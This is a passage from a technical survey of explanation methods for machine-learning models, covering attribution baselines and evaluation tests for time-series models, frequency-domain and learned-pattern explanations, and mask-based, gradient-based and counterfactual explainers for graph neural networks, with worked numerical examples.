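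The zero baseline misleads clinicians because an oxygen saturation of zero is far more dangerous than any reading in the table, so even the low value of 91% appears to protect the patient. The mean baseline can hide a change. If a drug brings a patient's heart rate down from 140 to the mean of 80, the new reading scores 0 and the explanation omits the drop. A doctor who wants to know why an alarm went off at a particular moment needs the previous reading or a generated continuation of the series as the baseline. The mean is better suited to explaining why this patient's risk is higher than most.

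The baseline can also determine which method wins a deletion test. Zhao and colleagues ran 27 comparisons across three datasets and three types of forecaster. TempShap's ranking beat leave-one-out in 26 of them when they replaced deleted cells with the mean, but in only 11 when they used values predicted from the remaining cells. TempShap computed its scores with the mean in both cases, so part of its advantage in the first test may have come from using the same baseline for the scores and the test.

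### How the methods compare

Jang and colleagues compared TIMING with 13 other methods and argued that the usual deletion tests are unfair to methods with signed scores. If one removed reading raises the prediction by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, removing both at once changes nothing, although both mattered. Their alternative, the *cumulative prediction difference*, removes cells one at a time in order of importance and adds up the sizes of the changes:

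$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert f(x_k) - f(x_{k+1}) \big\rVert_1$$

Here $x_k$ is the grid after removing the top $k$ cells. The table shows results for predicting death in MIMIC-III, with removed cells set to zero. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing the top 20% of cells together.

| Method | CPD, top 50 cells | Comprehensiveness (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.44 |
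| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.12 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 23.37 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 1.63 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | −0.94 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.25 |
| FIT | 0.015 | 0.01 |

TIMING leads on one measure, and Extrmask leads by a wide margin on the other. Another check supports the argument about signs. When the researchers ranked cells by the size of their integrated-gradients scores and masked the top 10%, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. When they took the sign of the same scores into account, only 85.5% did, a better result than Extrmask's 93.0%. Much of the apparent advantage of mask methods may therefore come from selecting cells that push the prediction in the same direction. But the CPD has a weakness too, because a prediction that swings back and forth on unrealistic inputs also produces a large total.

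Preserving stretches of the series helped TIMING less on hospital data than it appears from the table. When values were replaced with the mean instead of zero, TIMING's CPD was 0.177 and that of integrated gradients was 0.172, each with a standard error of 0.011. The gain was much larger on boiler sensor data, where TIMING scored 1.259 and integrated gradients 0.759, also with mean replacement.

TimeX++ did poorly in this comparison but well in its developers' tests. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend the method, which trains one network to produce masks for a whole dataset. Its starting point is the *information bottleneck*, which looks for a part $X'$ of the series that minimises

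$$I(X; X') - \alpha \, I(X'; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $Y$ is the model's prediction. The explanation should retain little of the series but enough to recover the prediction.

Mutual information is too hard to compute here, so TimeX++ replaces both terms. One penalty keeps each cell's probability of selection, $\pi_{i,t}$, close to a preset value. A second penalty, the average of $|\pi_{i,t} - \pi_{i,t+1}|$, favours continuous stretches. A second network fills in the unselected cells to make a realistic series, and training pushes the original model's prediction for this series towards its prediction for the real one. The preset value for attribution is 0.5, so the first penalty pulls cells towards an even chance of selection and doesn't by itself make the explanation small. The second penalty can also blur an explanation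 when the model relied on a single reading.

On four synthetic datasets with planted patterns, TimeX++ had an AUPRC of 0.76 to 0.95, compared with 0.69 to 0.87 for its predecessor TimeX and 0.33 to 0.87 for integrated gradients. When a similar task had four variables instead of one, the score for integrated gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.33, while the score for TimeX++ fell from 0.85 to 0.76. The larger drop for integrated gradients fits the confusion of axes that Ismail and colleagues described.

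The extended framework can also edit a series to obtain a different prediction, changing only the readings that its mask selects. On heart traces, the mask selected about 8% of the readings, and the edits produced the requested class 85% of the time. A competing method, CoMTE, always succeeded but changed every reading.

The results of Jang and colleagues are hard to reconcile with those of Zheng and colleagues because the studies differ in several ways. Jang and colleagues mainly explained a small recurrent network and measured changes in its output, whereas Zheng and colleagues explained a transformer and compared attribution scores with planted patterns. Zheng and colleagues also left TIMING out of their attribution tests. On real data, they masked the top 10% of cells and measured how well the model still performed, so a lower figure meant a better explanation. On brain recordings of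 epilepsy, Dynamask scored 0.816 and TimeX++ 0.845 when the mean replaced the masked cells. When zeros replaced them, the scores were 0.361 and 0.355, so the replacement value made far more difference than the choice between the two methods.

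## Time series: patterns, frequencies and delays that scores per time step miss

A score for every reading can be accurate and still explain little. To show this, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built by hand a small network that separates slow waves, at about 1 cycle per second, from fast ones, at about 4. One filter passes only frequencies below 2.5 cycles per second, another passes only those above, and the network measures the strength of each filter's output. Integrated gradients over time highlighted points at regular intervals along the wave, which gives a reader little idea of how the network decides. Applied to frequencies instead, the same method assigned all the credit to the 1-cycle or the 4-cycle component, which matches the network's design.

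No single reading carries the evidence here, because a frequency is a relation between many readings. The Fourier transform rewrites $N$ readings $x_n$ as $N$ wave components:

$$y_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}$$

A cosine wave of height 1 that completes a whole number of cycles in 100 readings has a component of size 5 at its frequency. Setting one reading to zero changes each component by at most 0.1, or 2% of that peak. Leave-one-out may therefore give every reading a tiny score even when the class depends only on the frequency.

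### Moving attribution to the frequency domain

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, add two layers in front of a trained model. One applies the Fourier transform $T$, and the next one reverses it:

$$f(x) = f\big( T^{-1}( T(x) ) \big)$$

The predictions stay the same and the model needs no retraining. Between the two layers, the input is expressed as frequencies, so an attribution method can score them there.

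Their main version, DFT-LRP, extends relevance propagation by one step. Write $r_k$ for the size of component $k$ and $\varphi_k$ for its phase, the point in its cycle where the wave starts. Component $k$ contributes $\frac{r_k}{\sqrt{N}} \cos(2\pi k n/N + \varphi_k)$ to reading $n$. Each frequency receives a share of the reading's relevance $R_n$ in proportion to this contribution:

$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n} \cos\!\Big( \frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k \Big) \frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

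(The paper's own condensed formula omits $1/\sqrt{N}$ and reverses the sign of the phase, which conflicts with its inverse transform.)

For example, one cycle of a sine wave might have four readings, $x = (0, 1, 0, -1)$, to which relevance propagation gives scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The transform gives $r_1 = r_3 = 1$, with phases of −90° and 90°, and $r_0 = r_2 = 0$. The ratios $R_n / x_n$ are 0, 1, 0 and −1, taking 0/0 as 0. For $k = 1$, the cosines at the two nonzero readings are 1 and −1, so $R_1 = \frac{1}{2}(1 + 1) = 1$, and the same calculation gives $R_3 = 1$. For real-valued readings, components 1 and 3 are mirror images that describe the same frequency, so all the relevance, 2 in total, goes to the frequency of one cycle per four readings. Because the formula divides by $x_n$, in practice it needs a small constant to keep readings near zero from producing very large scores.

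Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects which of four frequencies are present in a signal of 2,560 readings. On average, the method assigned 94% of the positive relevance to the correct frequencies, or 80% when the signal was noisy. The plain gradient assigned 51% and 46%. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did as well as relevance propagation when given the same extra layers, so on this simple network the gain came from the change of domain.

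A variant splits the signal into short windows to show when each frequency mattered. With windows a tenth of the signal's length, the share of attribution on the correct frequencies fell from 94% to 36%, because a short window can't separate similar frequencies.

The frequency view also exposed shortcuts. The researchers added noise to recordings of the spoken digit zero, but not to other digits, and trained a classifier on them. Its relevance per time step differed from a normal classifier's mainly in the silence before and after the word. Its relevance per frequency was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. Tests confirmed the shortcut, as the model classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero whatever the digit. In a heartbeat classifier, frequency zero, which is the average level of the trace, had the most relevance in 44.3% of cases, whereas a cardiologist would look at the shape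 of the beat. Only the relevance scores support this second finding, and shifting the traces up or down would test it directly.

Kechris and colleagues extend integrated gradients to any smooth, reversible transform of the input. For a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor, deleting the top 3% of frequency components changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. The comparison favours frequencies, because deleting one component alters every reading in the window. For a seizure detector, they separated the brain recording into statistically independent sources. Keeping only the highest-scoring source changed the predicted probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a random one. They warn that a badly chosen transform also produces clean-looking maps, which may mislead.

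### Learned patterns and named regions

A Fourier transform always uses the same waves. TimeSAE, by Oublal and colleagues, learns its patterns from data with a *sparse autoencoder*. An encoder $E$ turns a series into a long list of pattern strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder $g$ rebuilds the series from the list. The main parts of the training objective are

$$\lVert x - g(E(x)) \rVert^2 + \eta \, \lVert E(x) \rVert_0 + \lVert f(x) - f(g(E(x))) \rVert^2$$

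where $\lVert E(x) \rVert_0$ counts the active patterns and $\eta$ sets how strongly to penalise them. The last term asks the explained model $f$ to give the rebuilt series the same prediction as the original. Without it, the patterns would describe the data, whether or not the model used them. Two further terms train the autoencoder to handle new combinations of patterns and to reflect how changing a pattern changes the prediction.

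Oublal and colleagues test whether the model relies on the patterns by switching off the relevant ones, rebuilding the series and measuring how far the prediction moves. TimeSAE had the largest effect on three of five datasets. CounTS, which explains a prediction by showing which input changes would alter it, scored higher on heart traces (1.86 against 1.78) and on the movements of long jumpers (1.89 against 1.86). The score compares the altered series with the original rather than with a rebuild with no patterns switched off, so a poor rebuild can also raise it.

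In a separate test on synthetic data, removing the prediction-matching term lowered the score from 2.12 to 1.31. But the paper reports identical results for the full method on the synthetic dataset and on a real energy dataset, which suggests an error in one of the tables.

The patterns have no names at first. A separate classifier learns to distinguish the pattern strengths of labelled examples, such as jumps with a bad take-off, from those of random examples. Its success shows that the strengths are associated with the label, and the removal test shows that the model's output depends on them. Neither test rules out that the pattern called "bad take-off" also contains running speed and that the model responds only to the speed. Changing the take-off while keeping the speed constant would test this.

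GRAIL, by Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), scores features of regions that experts already name, such as the P wave, QRS spike and T wave of a heartbeat. Annotations or an automatic segmenter mark the regions, and GRAIL describes each one by features such as its level, trend and peak. To remove a feature, it draws a replacement value and generates a new, realistic version of the region. The scores are *Owen values*, which are computed like Shapley values but averaged only over orderings that keep each region's features together.

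The researchers measured the correlation between the regions' scores and the model's response to removing each region. They removed regions in two ways, by generating a realistic replacement and by filling in neutral values.

| Method | Synthetic: generated | Synthetic: neutral | Heartbeats: generated | Heartbeats: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| Kernel SHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 |
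| Integrated gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 |

GRAIL ranks first when the test removes regions the way GRAIL does, but on synthetic data the ranking reverses completely when the test uses neutral values instead. On heartbeat data, GRAIL remains useful under both tests. The generator's uncertainty estimates did not match held-out data well.

GRAIL can score facts about the patient, such as age and sex, on the same scale as the signal. In a model that detects thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, age had a higher average score than any region of the heartbeat, and age and sex together received 24.8% of the total. A hospital would want to know this before trusting the model to read heart traces.

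Familiar names can also make an explanation too easy to believe. In the paper's opening example, the model supposedly diagnosed a 68-year-old with the condition because of the patient's age, despite a normal QRS spike. According to the caption of the same figure, the model found no such condition, mainly because of the QRS spike. Both accounts sound medically reasonable. Menadjiev and colleagues have not yet tested GRAIL with doctors.

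### Delayed influence across a whole model

Engineers may also want a global explanation, such as which past variables a forecasting model generally uses and at what delay. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that existing scores confuse direct influence with influence that passes through a later reading. Suppose a model forecasts the next value from two readings, and the later one depends partly on the earlier one, $x_2 = \delta x_1 + \text{noise}$. Compare

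$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$$

Only $f_2$ uses $x_1$ directly, but a score based on how well $x_1$ alone predicts the forecast gives $x_1$ credit in both models, because $x_1$ helps to predict $x_2$. With $\beta = \delta = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$, an increase of 1 in $x_1$ raises the expected forecast by 1 under $f_1$ and lowers it by 1 under $f_2$. The score in the paper's proof does not depend on the direction of this change, so it is the same for both models.

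A second argument concerns readings that always move together. If $x_2$ always equals $\delta x_1$, the model

$$f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma (x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

makes the same forecasts as $f_1$ on all real data, because the bracket is zero. Gradient methods still credit $x_1$, since they register what would happen on inputs that never occur.

The proposed criterion is *DAG-faithfulness*, named after directed acyclic graphs, which are networks of arrows without loops. An arrow runs from a past reading to a forecast if the reading adds information about the forecast when all the other inputs are known. A faithful explanation must imply the same pattern of dependence as this graph. It must therefore give the same scores for models that agree on real data, and a score of zero to any reading that adds no information beyond the other inputs. The paper proposes storing the scores in a table indexed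 by source variable, target variable and delay.

Its experiments gave these scores for $x_1$:

| Method | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under the criterion | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

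Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients correctly distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$, so the first argument does not apply to them. This result contradicts the paper's theorem, which covers Shapley values whose replacement values are chosen without regard to the other readings. In a linear model, these Shapley values are always zero for a reading with no weight. FIT and WinIT avoid false credit but miss the real influence in $f_2$, and Dynamask barely detects it.

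A table of delays doesn't solve the problem by itself either. TempShap already scores every past cell for every forecast horizon, so the dispute is mainly about how to calculate the scores. This is the view in the abstract, although a later passage attributes the problem to using a single number per input.

The criterion has its own problem with redundant readings. When $x_2$ always equals $\delta x_1$, neither reading adds anything once the other is known, so the criterion, applied strictly, gives both a score of zero, although together they determine the forecast. Leave-one-out fails in the same way when two passages state the same fact.

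### Recovering causes from a trained transformer

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about aggregated scores. They train a transformer to forecast several variables and use the relevance propagation of Achtibat and colleagues to score each past value. For source $j$, target $i$ and delay $\ell$, they average the size of the relevance over many examples:

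$$\tilde{G}_{j,i}^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{E}\big[ \, | R_{ij}^{(\ell)}(X) | \, \big]$$

They then keep the $k$ highest-scoring sources and delays for each target. In simulations with known causes, this matched or beat standard methods of causal discovery. Its advantage was clearest with many variables, long delays or changing conditions. Accuracy improved with more data. Attention weights from deep transformers revealed little about the causes.

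A theorem supports the approach under four assumptions: hidden variables create no false links, causes act with a delay, the model's window includes every true cause, and effects never cancel exactly. The theorem concerns the gradient of the true probability distribution, which a trained transformer and relevance propagation only approximate. In the simulations, hidden variables produced false links, and accuracy fell as their number grew. The approach also keeps the top $k$ causes for every variable, even one that has fewer than $k$.

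Wang and colleagues look for the causes in the world that produced the data, while DAG-faithfulness concerns the dependencies in the model. Their results are compatible for $f_1$ and $f_2$, where gradients give the right answer. They differ on $f_3$ because the theorem assumes that each variable has some independent noise, and $x_2$ has none there. Successive readings from a slow sensor can also have almost no independent noise.

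An explanation of a model should show what the model relies on, which may differ from the true causes of the outcome. If a model predicts hospital admissions from a shortcut, the explanation should show the shortcut.

### When the replacement value resembles one class

Tests of these explanations can mislead for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Suppose a machine's sensor stays near zero in normal operation and spikes during a fault. Replacing the spike with zeros changes the prediction from "fault" to "normal", while zeroing any part of a normal trace leaves the prediction unchanged. A deletion test would therefore rate the explanations of faults as excellent and those of normal traces as worthless, even if both were correct.

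*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) tests for this effect in two types of network on four datasets. Its measure, the *degradation score*, is the average gap between the predicted probability after removing the least relevant readings first and after removing the most relevant first. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The replacement values that scored highest on average often produced the largest differences between classes, so an average score can depend on how many examples of each class the dataset contains.

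They propose subtracting a penalty, which for two classes is half the difference between their scores:

$$\mathrm{DS}_{\text{adjusted}} = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \alpha \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \big| \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0 \big|$$

If two classes have equal numbers of examples and one scores 1 while the other scores 0, the average is 0.5, but the adjusted score with $\alpha = 1$ is 0. The penalty shows the imbalance but not whether the replacement value or the attribution method caused it. Reporting each class separately, with several replacement values, gives readers more information.

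### When positive and negative contributions cancel

A deletion test can score a wrong ranking above a correct one, because opposite contributions cancel when they are removed together. Suppose four readings contribute +3, −3, +1 and +1 to a model's output. A correct ranking by size puts +3 and −3 first, and removing both leaves the output unchanged. A wrong ranking puts the two +1 readings first, and removing them lowers the output by 2.

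The cumulative prediction difference of Jang and colleagues avoids this by removing readings one at a time. It gives the correct ranking a total of 3 + 3 = 6 and the wrong one a total of 2. A companion measure, *cumulative prediction preservation*, also removes readings one at a time but starts with the least important, so a lower total is better. It gives the correct ranking 2 and the wrong one 6.

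Jang and colleagues warn that the order of removal can also distort these totals. Suppose two readings contribute +3 each to a logit and two contribute −3 each, so the logit is 0 and the probability 0.5. Removing both positive readings and then both negative ones moves the probability by a total of about 1.0. Alternating between positive and negative moves it by about 1.8, because the probability keeps returning to 0.5, where it is most sensitive to changes in the logit. Users should therefore rank readings by size alone, ignoring their signs. To check the signs, they can remove the positive and negative readings in separate tests and see whether the output moves in the predicted direction.

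### Synthetic series with known evidence

Attribution scores can be tested without removing any data by using synthetic series with a pattern placed at a known position. The software package xaitimesynth, by Baer, builds each series as a background plus a pattern confined to a known window. In one example, the background is random noise over 100 steps, and the pattern is a single pulse for one class and a burst of oscillation for the other, each lasting 30 steps. The package then measures how well the scores match the window. One measure is the share of all attribution that falls inside the window, which would be 30% if the scores were spread evenly. Another checks only whether the highest score falls inside.

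Baer et al. (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions*, use such data to compare the results of removal tests with the known locations, separately for each class. If the scores mark the window equally well for both classes but a removal test gives better results for one, the difference is more likely to come from the test than from the scores.

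Location tests still mislead if the model uses something other than the planted pattern. For example, a pulse raises a series' average, so subtracting that average to center the series at zero lowers all the readings outside the window, and a model could use those instead. A model may also need only one of the two patterns. If it detects pulses and otherwise outputs "oscillation", it never uses the oscillation, so a faithful explanation would fail the location test for that class. Deleting the oscillation and running the model again would reveal this, because the prediction would stay the same. The window also marks only when a pattern occurs, so it can't confirm that an explanation has found the right frequency.

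## Graphs: learned masks and edge gradients

Dynamask explains a time-series prediction by learning which readings to keep. Two years earlier, Ying and colleagues had proposed the same idea for graphs in GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over a graph's edges. Many later methods copy its objective or try to fix its faults.

### GNNExplainer step by step

Suppose a GNN predicts from a social network that one member will take up basketball. GNNExplainer starts from that member's computation graph, which contains everything in the network that can influence the prediction. Within it, the method looks for the small subgraph $G_S$ that has the most mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

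$$\max_{G_S} \; \mathrm{MI}(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

The entropy $H$ measures the model's uncertainty. It is 0 when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. $H(Y)$ doesn't depend on the subgraph, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the model least uncertain. This objective would also favour a subgraph that made the model certain of tennis. To explain why the model predicted a particular class $y$, GNNExplainer therefore maximises the probability of $y$.

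A computation graph with 30 edges has about a billion subgraphs, too many to try one by one. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a mask value $\omega_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the edge by it, so the GNN runs on a graph whose edges can be present at, say, 0.7 strength. Gradient descent can then adjust all the mask values together. In the common implementations, it minimises

$$-\log P(y \mid A_c \odot \Omega) \; + \; \alpha \sum_{i,j} \omega_{ij} \; + \; \beta H(\Omega)$$

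Here $A_c$ is the table of ones and zeros that records which nodes are connected, $\Omega$ is the table of mask values, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The first term rewards a high probability for the original class, and the second charges for every edge that stays. The third penalises indecision:

$$H(\Omega) = -\frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{i,j} \big[ \omega_{ij} \log \omega_{ij} + (1 - \omega_{ij}) \log (1 - \omega_{ij}) \big]$$

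This term is zero when every mask value is 0 or 1 and largest when they are all 0.5.

After 100 to 300 steps of gradient descent, a threshold removes the edges with low values. Ying and colleagues chose the highest threshold that left a connected piece of at least a given size around the explained node. In their tests with planted patterns, they set this minimum to the pattern's size, which someone explaining a real prediction would not know. For real graphs they set it to 10.

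The theory behind the soft mask is weak. Ideally, the method would average the model's uncertainty over many random subgraphs, but it runs the model once on the average of those subgraphs. Ying and colleagues justify this with Jensen's inequality, which assumes convexity, and admit that neural networks don't satisfy the assumption. Even for a convex function, the inequality would make the uncertainty on the average graph a lower bound, not the upper bound they describe. Low uncertainty on the average graph therefore doesn't guarantee low uncertainty on real subgraphs. Ying and colleagues rely instead on their observation that the method often finds good explanations.

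A second mask selects node features. Setting a feature to zero barely changes it if its value is already close to zero, even when that value is informative. GNNExplainer therefore replaces masked features with values sampled from the data.

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on random graphs with planted patterns, such as five-node "houses" and 3-by-3 grids, where a node's class depended on its place in the pattern. It found the planted edges 17.1% more accurately on average than gradients and attention weights did, and up to 43.0% more accurately on the grids. For molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, it highlighted carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists know to be mutagenic.

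### Four neighbours

A small example shows what such a mask leaves out. Suppose a one-layer linear GNN classifies a node by adding up contributions of +3, +1, −2 and 0 from its four neighbours. With mask values $\omega_1$ to $\omega_4$, the score is

$$z = 3\omega_1 + \omega_2 - 2\omega_3 + 0\,\omega_4$$

The score on the full graph is 2, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.88 for the positive class. Gradient descent raises the mask values of the two supporting neighbours to 1 and lowers that of the opposing neighbour to 0. This raises the score to 4 and the probability to 0.98, so the model's prediction is more confident on the explanation than on the full graph.

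The fourth neighbour doesn't affect the score, so without a size penalty its mask value stays near its starting point, typically about 0.5. With a size penalty of 0.005, the setting Ying and colleagues used, the value falls to 0.

| Neighbour's contribution | Edge gradient | Mask, no size penalty | Mask, size penalty | Mask for the opposite class, size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
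| +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | about 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the size penalty, the opposing neighbour and the irrelevant one both have a mask value of 0, so a reader can't tell them apart. If the node were a bank customer flagged for fraud, the explanation would show two suspicious contacts but omit a third who counted strongly in the customer's favour. The mask also gives the first two neighbours the same value, although one contributes three times as much as the other. The gradients preserve both distinctions, and in this simple model they equal the leave-one-out scores.

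The explanation also depends on the strength of the size penalty. Adding the +1 neighbour to the +3 neighbour raises the log-probability by only 0.03, so with a penalty of 0.05, the best mask would drop the +1 neighbour and leave the +3 neighbour as the whole explanation.

### When the mask follows the sign of the gradient

An *edge gradient* is the gradient of the output with respect to an edge's weight, taken at the real weight of 1:

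$$a_{ij} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega_{ij}}$$

One backward pass computes the gradients of all edges. He, Mishne and colleagues (2025) examined how these gradients relate to GNNExplainer's masks in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*. They proved that in a one-layer linear GNN, the best subgraph under GNNExplainer's objective consists of exactly the edges with positive contributions, as in the example. For deeper networks, they considered one edge at a time and proved that its best mask value is 1 if the gradient is positive at every weight from 0 to 1, and 0 if the gradient is negative throughout.

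The penalties mostly reinforce this behaviour. The size penalty pushes every mask value down by the same amount. The penalty for indecision has no effect at 0.5, but it speeds up a value's move towards 0 or 1 once that move has started.

Experiments on synthetic data matched the theory. In one task, a one-layer GNN classified nodes by whether they had more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means identical up to scale) with masks from a simple rule that keeps every edge whose gradient is clearly positive. In a harder task, a four-layer GNN predicted a node's distance from the nearest infected node, and the similarity was 0.85.

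The theory also suggests a partial remedy for the missing negative evidence, which is to run GNNExplainer a second time for the opposite class. The second mask highlights the edges that counted against the original prediction. In the red-and-blue task, subtracting it from the first mask gave scores with a similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients. In the four-neighbour example, the subtraction gives 1, 1, −1 and 0, which restores the signs but not the sizes. With two classes, this method takes two optimisations, while computing the gradients takes one backward pass.

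How often the condition holds depends on the task. He, Mishne and colleagues varied the weight of each edge from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05, using three types of GNN with one to five layers. On five datasets where the GNN classified nodes, a small percentage of gradients changed sign. On three datasets where it classified whole graphs, such as molecules, almost all did. The masks still resembled the gradient signs, possibly because the penalties push mask values towards 0 or 1, but the theorem doesn't cover these cases.

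The gradient for an edge can change sign even in a linear GNN, because information can cross the same edge in several layers. Suppose an edge with mask value $\omega$ contributes $4\omega^2$ through a route that uses it twice and $-3\omega$ through a route that uses it once. At $\omega = 1$ the edge adds 4 − 3 = 1 to the score, so it supports the prediction. But the gradient, $8\omega - 3$, is negative when $\omega$ is below 0.375 and positive when it is above. Gradient ascent on the score therefore moves the mask value from 0.5 up to 1, but from 0.3 down to 0. At $\omega = 1$ the gradient is 5, which has the right sign but is five times the effect of removing the edge.

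Scoring the edge separately in each layer avoids part of this problem. In a linear GNN, the output changes in proportion to an edge's weight in any single layer, so the gradient for that layer equals the effect of removing the edge there.

### One network that produces all the masks

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every prediction, which is slow when there are millions of nodes to explain. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces PGExplainer, which trains one small network to produce the masks. This network computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each edge from the vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ that the GNN has computed for its two ends. When the prediction concerns a single node, the small network also receives that node's vector, because an edge may matter for one node and not for another.

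During training, PGExplainer converts each score into a random mask value:

$$\omega_{ij} = \sigma\!\left( \frac{s_{ij} + \log \epsilon - \log(1 - \epsilon)}{\tau} \right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the values come to 0 or 1. With a score of 2 and a temperature of 0.1, about 95% of draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9. Most edges are therefore almost entirely kept or removed, but the function is smooth enough for gradient descent. Training adjusts the small network so that the GNN's predictions on the masked graphs match its original predictions across many graphs at once. According to *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the training objective also includes a penalty that keeps explanations small.

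Once trained, PGExplainer needs no further optimisation to explain a new graph. In tests on graph classification, it ranked the known explanatory edges up to 24.7% better than the leading earlier method. Sharing one network makes explanations more consistent, since edges whose endpoints have the same vectors get the same scores. But a pattern that was rare in training may get a poor mask, and a reader couldn't tell this from the mask alone.

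### A gate for every edge in every layer

An edge may carry useful information in one layer and none in the next, but GNNExplainer and PGExplainer give it a single value for the whole network. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, give each edge a separate gate in each layer. Their method, GraphMask, replaces the message $m$ that passes from node $u$ to node $v$ in layer $k$ with

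$$\tilde{m}_{u,v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)} \, m_{u,v}^{(k)} + \big( 1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)} \big) \, b^{(k)}$$

A gate value $z$ of 1 keeps the message, and 0 replaces it with a learned baseline $b$. Without the baseline, a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most of them disappear, and an edge might then look important only because it keeps the number of messages normal. The gates can reach exactly 0, which guarantees that the original message has no influence, whereas a small positive value could still let information through.

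Like PGExplainer, GraphMask trains one small network on many examples. The network is trained to keep as few messages as possible while the GNN's output stays within a set tolerance. It computes whether to keep each message from the message itself and the two nodes' current vectors, without access to later layers or the final prediction.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues imposed this restriction to prevent *hindsight bias*. A search that is given the model's answer can find a tiny subgraph that produces the same answer, even if the model needed much more information to reach it. They demonstrated this with a GNN that predicts whether a node has more edges of one colour than of another, for example more black edges than blue. A faithful explanation should include all the edges of both colours, because the GNN has to compare them. GNNExplainer kept a single black edge, which is enough to produce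 the answer "more black". Every edge it kept was relevant, but it found only 16.8% of the relevant edges. GraphMask found all of them, and 98.8% of the edges it kept were relevant. When the gates were optimised separately for each graph, GraphMask found only 26.2% of the relevant edges. Integrated gradients, which needs no training, found 93.5%, and 88.3% of the edges it selected were relevant.

The result matters whenever a model compares evidence for and against a prediction. If a bank's model approves applicants who have repaid more loans than they have missed, a sufficient subgraph could consist of one repaid loan. That subgraph would preserve the decision without showing that the model compares repaid loans with missed ones.

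Because each layer has its own gates, GraphMask can also show which layers use each kind of edge, which a single mask for the whole network cannot. In a three-layer question-answering GNN, it kept edges between different expressions for the same person or thing only in the first layer. The later layers relied on edges between exactly matching phrases and on edges within a document.

### The smallest change that flips the prediction

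A *counterfactual explanation* shows what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) defines it as the closest graph with a different prediction:

$$G^* = \arg\min_{G'} \Delta(G, G') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G') \neq f(G)$$

The distance $\Delta$ can be the number of edges added or removed. In the four-neighbour example, deleting the edge to the +3 neighbour changes the score from 2 to −1 and flips the prediction. No other single deletion does, so the counterfactual explanation is that edge alone. The edge is necessary for the prediction, whereas GNNExplainer's mask selects a set of edges sufficient to produce it.

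*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve et al., 2021) searches for such deletions with gradient descent on a mask, much as GNNExplainer does, but rewards a change of class. On three datasets with planted patterns, it found counterfactuals for most predictions and removed fewer than three edges on average. It chose edges known to be crucial at least 94% of the time. RCExplainer, another counterfactual method, learns the boundaries between classes from many graphs at once, then looks for edges whose removal moves a graph across a boundary.

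*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) points out that both methods only remove edges. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *ATEX-CF*, use a loan example to show why this can fail. The model approves applicants who have an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so the model rejects her. Deleting edges leaves her with fewer connections and can't change the outcome, but adding one edge does.

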